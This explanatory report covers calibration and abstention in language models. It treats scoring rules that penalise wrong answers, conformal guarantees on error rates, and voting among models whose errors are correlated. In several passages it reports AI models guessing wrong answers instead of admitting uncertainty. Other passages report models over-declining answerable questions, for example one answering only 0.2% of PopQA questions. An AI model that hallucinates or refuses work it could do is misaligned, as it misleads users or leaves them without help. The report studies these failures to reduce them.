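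Probes generalize less well. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that they worked reasonably well on new questions of a familiar kind but not consistently in a different field, such as mathematics after training on facts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reported near-random results outside the training data, even on similarly structured questions.

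The retailer's assistant could become overconfident without any change to the assistant itself. Suppose it reports 95% confidence on every request, and decides 97% of routine returns and 77% of disputed deliveries correctly. If disputes make up 10% of requests, its overall accuracy is 95% and it looks perfectly calibrated. In December, disputes rise to 30% of requests. The assistant still reports 95%, but its accuracy falls to 91%. To catch this in advance, the retailer has to compare confidence with accuracy separately for each kind of request, using enough marked decisions of each kind to detect a difference.

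## Scoring rules that reward admitting ignorance

Confidence figures prevent errors only if something acts on them. When its confidence is too low, a system can abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by test scores, so how a test scores "I don't know" can affect how the finished model behaves.

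### Why guessing wins

Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model A that admits when it is unsure and never hallucinates, and a model B that is identical except that it always guesses when unsure. Model B scores higher on every test graded this way.

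In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues give a real case from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.09 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. The accuracy gap did not come from a difference in knowledge. When the researchers told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

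Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, a reply of "I don't know" could score only 3 or 4 out of 10 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors scores 5 or 6.

### Penalties and answer thresholds

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points, a correct one still earns 1, and abstaining earns 0. The expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when

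p > L / (1 + L) = t

The answer threshold t is the lowest confidence at which answering is worthwhile. It is 0% when there is no penalty for a wrong answer (L = 0), and rises to 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. A retailer would choose L by comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of passing a request to an employee.

The three versions of the refund assistant from the discussion of calibration show what the penalty does. Each gets eight of ten decisions right, but they report different confidence. If each answers only when its confidence is above t, their total scores are:

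| Penalty L | Threshold t | Always 80% | 95% on six, 60% on four | 99% on six, 90% on four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With L = 3, the version that reports 95% and 60% answers six requests correctly and passes on the other four. The version that reports 99% and 90% reports high enough confidence to answer all ten, and it loses six points for its two errors. The version that always reports 80% can only answer all ten requests or none.

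Penalties for wrong answers have long been common in school exams, and C. K. Chow published an analysis in 1970 of when a recognition system should reject a case. Kalai and colleagues add the open rubric, a scoring rule stated in the question itself. In their main version, abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns 0. This gives the same incentive as a penalty of L, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns one scale into the other. They argue that a model can then guess only when the rule favours it. They also want test makers to add open rubrics to the main tests, since separate hallucination tests rarely affect the rankings that developers care about.

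### Why initial training produces guesses

Scoring rules explain why models keep guessing. Kalai and colleagues explain separately why models guess in the first place, by comparing writing valid statements with recognising them.

In the recognition task, half of the examples are valid statements from error-free training data and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task by accepting a statement when the model's probability for it exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

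error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when recognising − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares how often statements above the cut-off occur in the model's output and in the training data.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of recognition mistake. The first is accepting an error. All E errors in the task share half the examples equally, so each has a weight of 1/(2E). The model accepts an error only if it writes it with a probability above the cut-off of 1/E, which is more than twice that weight. The second mistake is rejecting valid statements to which the model gives a low probability. When δ is small, the model writes improbable statements about as often as they occur in the training data. At most V of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of no more than 1/E, so their total probability is at most V/E. Nearly all the rest of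 what the model writes below the cut-off is false.

Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern connects people to dates. A model cannot recognise the right date for someone who never appeared in its training data, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. To estimate how often such questions arise, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing: the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Their lower bound on the error rate for isolated facts holds with at least 99% probability:

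error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered exactly once, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays with s = 20% and δ = 0, the bound is about 18% with 100 million examples but under 8% with one million, so the earlier 20% minimum is an approximation for very large amounts of data. Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method that gets an error rate close to s, so the bound can't be improved much.

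The proof assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training data, that facts are independent of one another, and that each fact can be written in only one way. The most important assumption is that δ is small, which is a weak form of calibration. It concerns how often the model writes certain text, not the confidence it states. Initial training pushes δ towards zero. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors and has a large δ, so later training can reduce hallucination below the bound by making abstentions more frequent than they are in the training data.

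The bound also leaves some errors unexplained. Other people usually mention a published book or article many times, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet invented references have been a notorious form of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because the model is poorly suited to storing such facts.

### An experiment with hidden and stated rules

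Kalai and colleagues tested four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to find out whether scoring rules discourage an effective safeguard. The safeguard was a consistency check in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted. Otherwise, the model abstained.

The researchers ran the test with the scoring rule hidden and again with it stated in each question. The stated rule with L = 0 told models never to abstain, so there the check chose the better of the two answers instead. Each cell shows the average score per question without the check and then with it:

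| Scoring rule | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, L = 0 | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Hidden, L = 1 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| Stated, L = 0 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Stated, L = 1 | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first row shows ordinary accuracy. The check lowered it for all four models, so a developer that selected models by accuracy would have rejected the check each time. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, this share fell from 44% to 14%, though the model also gave seven fewer correct answers per 100 questions. For Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained on about a third of the questions, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

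A penalty alone reversed this, since every model gained from the check at L = 1 even with the rule hidden. Stating the rule also raised scores at L = 1 even without the check, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, because both models adjusted how often they answered. The improvement at L = 0 is weaker evidence for open rubrics, because the stated rule came with a different form of the check.

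At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models abstained more than at L = 1, but without the check they still scored below zero. Fewer than 75% of their answers were right at L = 3 and fewer than 90% at L = 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hidden scoring rules are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. Their three categories also do not cover hedged replies such as "I would guess 1987".

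### Current hallucination rates

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a penalty into a test of factual knowledge. Its original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the same as L = 1. The hallucination rate uses a different denominator:

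hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable failed to answer 21 of every 100 questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. A reader could mistake that figure for the share of all questions the model got wrong, which is about 12%.

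The lowest hallucination rate belongs to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, calls this the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, so Carbon's accuracy must be 45% or more. It cannot be much above 65%, because its net score would then exceed 64 and displace one of the three Fable settings at the top of the leaderboard. The table shows both ends of that range, with scores at L = 3 and L = 9 calculated from the same answers:

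| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Carbon, if 45% accurate | Carbon, if 65% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 45 | 65 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 9 | 52.7 | 33.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Score at L = 1 | 67 | 43 | 64 |
| Score at L = 3 | 43 | 38 | 61 |
| Score at L = 9 | −29 | 24 | 52 |

Fable gives between five and eight times as many wrong answers as Carbon, a much smaller ratio than their hallucination rates suggest. It also answers at least 14 more questions correctly. Fable is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer about equals the credit for a correct one, but Carbon is better when the penalty is higher, at L = 9. This assumes neither model would change its behaviour if told about the higher penalty.

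Hallucination rates can also change with a model's settings. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, October 2026) reported that Carbon had a higher rate than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis had tested Carbon at high reasoning effort for that launch, but the lowest rate on the leaderboard comes from the medium setting.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. The net score is harder to game this way because declining every question earns no points. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the leader scored 13. The top score has since risen to 67, even though version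 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Leaked answers probably explain little of the rise, since 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions.

This test also partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as one of nine tests in the company's main ranking of models, so wrong answers now lower a score that developers advertise.

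### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open rubric is useful only if a model compares its chance of being right with the threshold. Asking a model to abstain when unsure does not guarantee this. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the scoring rule was stated with a threshold of t = 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should not reduce abstention, but it did so by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and 5.5 points without it.

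Most of the jump in abstention from 20% to 91% came from the wording, since the same line raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Reporting only the jump would have made the models look cautious. Moon also checked whether models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one. A model with fixed beliefs would never do this if it followed the rule, but in the worst case it happened on 40% of the questions.

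The models might have followed the rule but misjudged their chances of being right. To test this, Moon showed them their own answers and told them how likely each was to be correct. A model told 70%, for example, should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, yet on ordinary questions they abstained only two to four points more often at a threshold of 90% than at 50%.

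These results do not carry over directly to leading models, which did abstain more at higher thresholds in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. Stronger models can still respond poorly to the numbers, though. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a correct answer, a penalty β for a wrong one and a reward γ for abstaining. Answering pays when

p > (β + γ) / (1 + β)

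With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4, the threshold is 70%. Raising the penalty to 100 moves the threshold to 99.4%, but the model withheld 47% of the answers it would have got wrong, compared with 48% before. When the reward was raised to 40, it withheld 78% of them. At that reward it should have abstained every time, since a correct answer earns only 1 point, but it still gave 68% of the answers it could get right.

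### Declining too much

A model can also avoid errors by declining questions it could have answered. Zong and colleagues gave models questions from PopQA, many about obscure people and things, and told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The share of questions answered fell from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini and from 96% to 0.2% for the small model Llama-3-8B. An assistant that answered as rarely as Llama-3-8B would send 9,980 of the retailer's 10,000 daily refund requests to employees.

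To tell useful caution from blanket refusal, Zong and colleagues made the models give a best guess after every abstention. They could then calculate two figures:

- **Errors caught:** the share of would-be wrong answers that the model withheld.
- **Correct answers kept:** the share of would-be right answers that it gave.

Adding the share of errors withheld to the share of correct answers kept, then subtracting 1, gives 0 for a model that abstains at random and 1 for one that withholds only its errors. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its errors but kept only 47% of its correct answers, for a score of 0.35. With I-CALM, which includes a request for a confidence figure, the scoring rule and principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence", it withheld 64% and kept 81%, for a score of 0.44. Withholding the same number of answers, starting with those given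 the lowest stated confidence, scored slightly higher, at 0.48, but I-CALM did better than this method on the other two models.

Tests need both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a model can do well on unanswerable ones by declining too often. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixed 867 ordinary questions with 213 that had no supported answer, many of them about invented people and places. Qwen3-8B declined all of the unanswerable questions but also 36% of the ordinary ones. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the ordinary ones, and it got more of the ordinary questions right. A test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked Qwen3-8B first. Unanswerable questions can also be too easy to spot. A simple classifier using only letters and words separated the two kinds almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), so a model may decline because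 of a question's style.

### Training a model to abstain or filtering its answers

Developers could try to train a model to follow the threshold. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Its behavior also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 90%.

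*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) found no consistent gain from several changes to reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, and identified one possible reason. The training method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Under the paper's scoring rule, a higher threshold lowers the reward for every answer, right or wrong, by the same amount. If none of the responses is an abstention, changing the threshold doesn't affect how they compare, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that question.

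Terven and colleagues got better results by training a second copy of the model to predict whether an answer was right, and showing the answer only if the predicted probability exceeded the threshold. On trivia questions, this system answered 31% of the time, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. With a filter based on the original model's recalibrated confidence instead, the system answered 20% of the time, and 23% of those answers were wrong.

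Raising the threshold on a filter outside the model never increases the number of questions answered, provided the answers and their confidence figures stay the same. But the filter still depends on accurate probabilities. When Terven and colleagues applied their trained filter to a second set of questions without recalibrating it, 43% of the answers it let through were wrong, and the system scored worse than one that always abstained. Moon's filter failed in the same way when moved from trivia to PopQA's more obscure subjects.

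## Answer thresholds with a statistical guarantee

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases where its confidence is above a threshold. The retailer has to choose a threshold that keeps errors acceptably low.

Suppose the refund assistant is confident on 80% of requests, where it errs 1% of the time, and unsure on the other 20%, where it errs 21% of the time. Together these give its usual error rate of 5%. If it answers only the requests it is confident about, the error rate on answered requests falls to 1%.

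A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on answered cases against coverage, the share of cases the system answers. The table gives points on the assistant's curve if it also answers some of the unsure group, picked at random:

| Coverage | Error rate on answered requests | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% | 80 |
| 85% | 2.2% | 185 |
| 90% | 3.2% | 290 |
| 95% | 4.2% | 395 |
| 100% | 5.0% | 500 |

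If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, the curve would be flat at 5%.

The retailer knows these rates only from a sample, so a threshold that gives a 1% error rate in the sample may give 2% on new requests. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, accounts for this sampling error.

### Sets that contain the right answer

The most common version, split conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers. Suppose the refund assistant must first decide which of 12 policy rules applies to a request, and gives each rule a probability. The procedure that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out has four steps:

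1. The retailer sets aside 1,000 random requests that played no part in building the assistant, and an employee marks the correct rule for each.
2. Each request gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the assistant gave to the correct rule. A high score means the assistant was badly wrong.
3. The retailer sorts the n scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error target. For 1,000 requests and a 5% target, 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score.
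4. For a new request, the set contains every rule whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 951st smallest score is 0.88, the set contains every rule with a probability of at least 12%. A request with a probability of 70% for "late delivery", 20% for "damaged goods" and very little for anything else gets a set of two rules, and the retailer might send the request to an employee.

The set contains the correct rule with at least 95% probability. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the labelled cases and the new case is equally likely, as when all are drawn at random from one population. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. It falls within the threshold if its rank is 951 or lower, which has a probability of 951/1,001, or just over 95%. The guarantee holds for any model and any score, however poor.

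The 95% is an average over the labelled sets the retailer might have drawn. The true figure varies from one set of 1,000 to another with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so the retailer's threshold could easily miss the correct rule on 4% or 6% of requests. The guarantee also covers all requests together, including those that get several rules. If only 60% of requests get a single rule, all the misses could be among them, giving those requests an error rate of 5/60, or 8.3%.

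### Guarantees for free text

A program can score 12 rules one by one, but it cannot list every acceptable reply to an open question. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that some methods use a batch of sampled answers as the list. These methods cannot guarantee a success rate higher than the share of questions for which the batch includes a correct answer.

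Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, does not need a list. It limits the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For abstention, the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. The rule picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers given on the n labelled cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

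With 1,000 labelled requests, a 5% target allows 49 wrong answers and a 1% target allows 9. The refund assistant's confident group would produce about 8 wrong answers, so the assistant would answer roughly 80% of requests under a 1% target.

The added 1 counts the new case as an error. If the retailer knew the new case's loss, it could choose the least cautious threshold that kept the average loss over all 1,001 cases within the target. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss would also be within the target. The actual rule counts the new case as an error whatever its actual loss, so the threshold is at least as cautious and the expected loss is no higher.

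This limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all cases, including the unanswered ones. The error rate among the answers given is often more useful, but it can rise when the threshold tightens, because the system may then withhold right answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their rule can fail badly for losses that rise in this way. One repair replaces each loss with the highest value it reaches at any more cautious setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with adjusting only the average loss. The second method is less conservative, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of very many labelled cases.

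In their version of conformal abstention, Xu and colleagues fix the share of questions the model answers and then put a lower limit on the accuracy of those answers. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, the limit is:

share of correct answers kept × overall accuracy / share answered

The refund assistant keeps 83.4% of its correct decisions when it answers 80% of requests, so the limit is 0.834 × 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 99%. The derivation treats accuracy on the labelled set as the true accuracy, so the limit is only approximate when that set is small.

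A system can also give a vaguer answer instead of none. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes conformal factuality, a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that falls back to less specific claims until one meets the guarantee. For example, an assistant might say that a parcel arrived in early March instead of on 3 March.

### Two experiments from 2026

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set a target of 5% for errors among the answers given. They tested seven open models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers, and used semantic entropy over ten samples as the confidence score. For each threshold, they calculated an upper confidence limit on the error rate, then chose the threshold with the highest coverage whose limit was within 5%. They repeated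 this on 100 random splits of the data:

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Error rate with threshold | Coverage | Splits with no valid threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 3.9% | 67% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 3.7% | 57% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 3.7% | 39% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 |
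| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 |

OpenChat-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B had similar accuracy, but OpenChat-3.5 could answer far more questions because its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better. With a looser confidence limit, based on Hoeffding's inequality, six of the seven models had no valid threshold in any split.

The proof divides the permitted chance of failure among all the candidate thresholds, but the experiments did not, so the formal guarantee does not strictly cover these results. The grader also counted any answer with a similarity of at least 0.6 to the reference as correct, and a guarantee can only limit the errors that the grader detects.

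Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, used conformal risk control with a target of 6.5%, counting wrong answers as a share of all problems. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems within a limit of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Their confidence score averages the most surprising 10% of the tokens in an answer, so it needs no extra runs. They chose thresholds using 500 labelled problems for DAPO and 300 each for Omni-MATH, a harder mathematics set, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test:

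| Test and token limit | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Coverage after | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4,000 | 41.4% → 33.9% | 18.9% → 7.1% | 41% | 17% |
| DAPO, 8,000 | 57.5% → 39.1% | 26.4% → 5.9% | 45% | 13% |
| Omni-MATH, 4,000 | 29.3% → 16.7% | 30.3% → 5.8% | 23% | 26% |
| Omni-MATH, 8,000 | 38.8% → 18.0% | 41.8% → 6.5% | 25% | 27% |
| LiveCodeBench, 8,000 | 62.8% → 54.7% | 11.8% → 4.8% | 60% | 8% |

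On Omni-MATH the model met its target, but a user who saw only its answers would find about a quarter of them wrong, not 6.5%.

The guarantee applies to the average over repeated draws of the problems, so the 7.1% on DAPO can exceed the target without contradicting it. When Chen and Li redrew the labelled and test problems 2,000 times at the 4,000-token limit, wrong answers averaged 6.4% on DAPO and 6.3% on Omni-MATH.

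### The cost of weak confidence scores

Even a perfect confidence score cannot avoid abstention if the model errs more often than the target allows. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of cases that must go unanswered to keep errors among answers within α:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

where μ is the error rate when the system answers everything. The formula describes a system whose unanswered cases are all errors. For the refund assistant and a 1% target, it gives 0.04/0.99, or 4% of requests. The assistant actually has to pass on 20%, because most of the requests it is unsure about are ones it would have decided correctly. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the models Kotte tested were wrong 80% of the time on average. With a 10% target, they would have to leave at least 78% of questions unanswered.

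*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two scores on short Python tasks with the same risk limit. The first was based on the probabilities the model gave to its own code, and meeting the limit with it required refusing more than 80% of tasks. The second was based on running many generated programs and measuring how many behaved alike, and it required refusing only 30%. Even if scores are pure noise, conformal sets contain the right answer as often as promised, but they have to include many random wrong answers to do so.

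### Failures within a subgroup

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B meet a 90% guarantee. Similarly, if disputed deliveries make up 10% of refund requests, the assistant could get half of them wrong and still keep errors to 5% of all requests, if it made no other errors.

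The usual fix is to calculate a separate threshold for each group, which requires enough labelled cases in every group. With 100 labelled disputes and a 5% target, the threshold is the 96th smallest score, and the true miss rate varies by about 2 percentage points from one labelled sample to another. With fewer than 19 labelled disputes, there are too few scores to set a threshold, so the answer set has to include every possible answer. No method can guarantee a useful answer set for every individual customer without further assumptions.

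### Cases unlike the labelled ones

Exchangeability is hard to justify once a system is in use. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several reasons: the documents a system searches change, developers update the model, and users adapt to earlier replies. For example, customers might learn which phrases get a refund.

Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, with a target error rate of 10% among the answers given. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests. Chen and Li also missed their target when they applied thresholds chosen on DAPO to Omni-MATH. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave wrong answers on 9.8% and 12.8% of problems at the two token limits, against a target of 6.5%. New thresholds based on 300 labelled Omni-MATH problems lowered these rates to 3.7% and 5.8%, without retraining.

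The retailer can correct for a change in the mix of requests by reweighting its labelled ones, provided the assistant performs as before on each kind of request. When disputes rise from 10% to 30% of requests in December, each labelled dispute gets a weight of 3 and every other request a weight of 7/9. Unequal weights make the threshold less certain, and here the 1,000 labelled requests give about as much precision as 690 equally weighted ones.

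For gradual change, the retailer can give recent cases more weight or use adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold each time the outcome of an answer becomes known. When Kotte split data by its original order to imitate gradual change, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 set-ups, and adaptive thresholds missed it in 1. In the 16 tests with a new dataset, adaptive thresholds did no better than fixed ones.

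A stricter monitor, which abstains unless the evidence so far supports answering, met the target in all 16. It needs feedback on whether every answer was right, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it gets feedback only on the answers it gives. For the retailer, full feedback could mean paying an employee to decide every request.

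### Agents with dependent steps

An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so the steps are not exchangeable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that applying split conformal prediction separately to each step gives no guarantee for the whole run. If the refund assistant looks up the wrong order, its next step starts from a situation that the labelled examples may not include.

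One solution is to treat each complete run as a single case, with one score and one label, as Chen and Li do for a model's reasoning and answer. The steps within a run can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. The same reasoning applies to confidence scores based on repeated samples. According to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), dependence among the samples for one question can make the answer sets larger, but the guarantee still holds.

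A score for the whole run is available only at the end, when it may be too late to prevent harm. The refund assistant would therefore have to prepare the refund, compute its score, and send the money only if the score passed the threshold. Agents that must take irreversible actions partway through a run need guarantees for individual steps, and those guarantees require explicit assumptions about how the steps depend on each other.

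## Voting, checking and proof

A system that abstains avoids errors by leaving cases to people. Extra runs and checks can remove errors from the cases it answers, as long as they don't repeat the original mistake.

### Majority voting

In majority voting, a system runs the same task several times and uses the most common answer. Suppose a task has two possible answers and each run is independently right with probability p. With three runs, the majority is right if two or three of them are right, which has a probability of

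p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 90%, this gives 72.9% + 24.3% = 97.2%. Five runs give 99.1%.

The two versions of the refund assistant that are each right 95% of the time respond very differently to voting:

| Runs per request | Wrong decisions a day, if it fails at random | Wrong decisions a day, if it fails only on gift-card orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 73 | 500 |
| 5 | 12 | 500 |

Voting can also reduce accuracy. If the assistant gets a certain kind of request right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three runs is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result for voters who share some circumstances, such as their training. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that those circumstances push every voter's chance of being right below 50%.

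Taking more votes can therefore produce more errors than taking a few. Suppose the assistant is right on 98% of runs for most requests but on only 23% of runs for the hardest 4%, which gives an overall accuracy of 95%. Voting over three runs per request cuts its wrong decisions from 500 a day to 358, but voting over five gives 367, and the number rises towards 400 as the retailer adds more runs.

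### How often models make the same mistake

Voting among different models should help if each has its own weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

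Newer results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts shared errors into a number of independent votes:

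effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, while a simulation with independent votes gave about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

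Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed strongly on a third of the items. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. The vote also scored lower than the best model on two other sets of questions, by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

The average correlation between pairs of models does not show how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that a vote can only choose an answer that some model gave, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. The same limit applies to a router, which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on the mathematics test MATH-500, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the questions, while a statistical model based on pairwise correlations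 predicted 2.3%. The measured figure rests on only 17 questions that every model failed, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%, and any mistakes in the answer key would raise it.

Choosing models for their differences slightly reduces wrong answers in majority votes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered on that benchmark. On several other benchmarks, the reduction was less than one per 100.

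Agreement is also a weak sign that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions and found rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement and correctness. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models, which was overconfident.

### What a verifier's acceptance is worth

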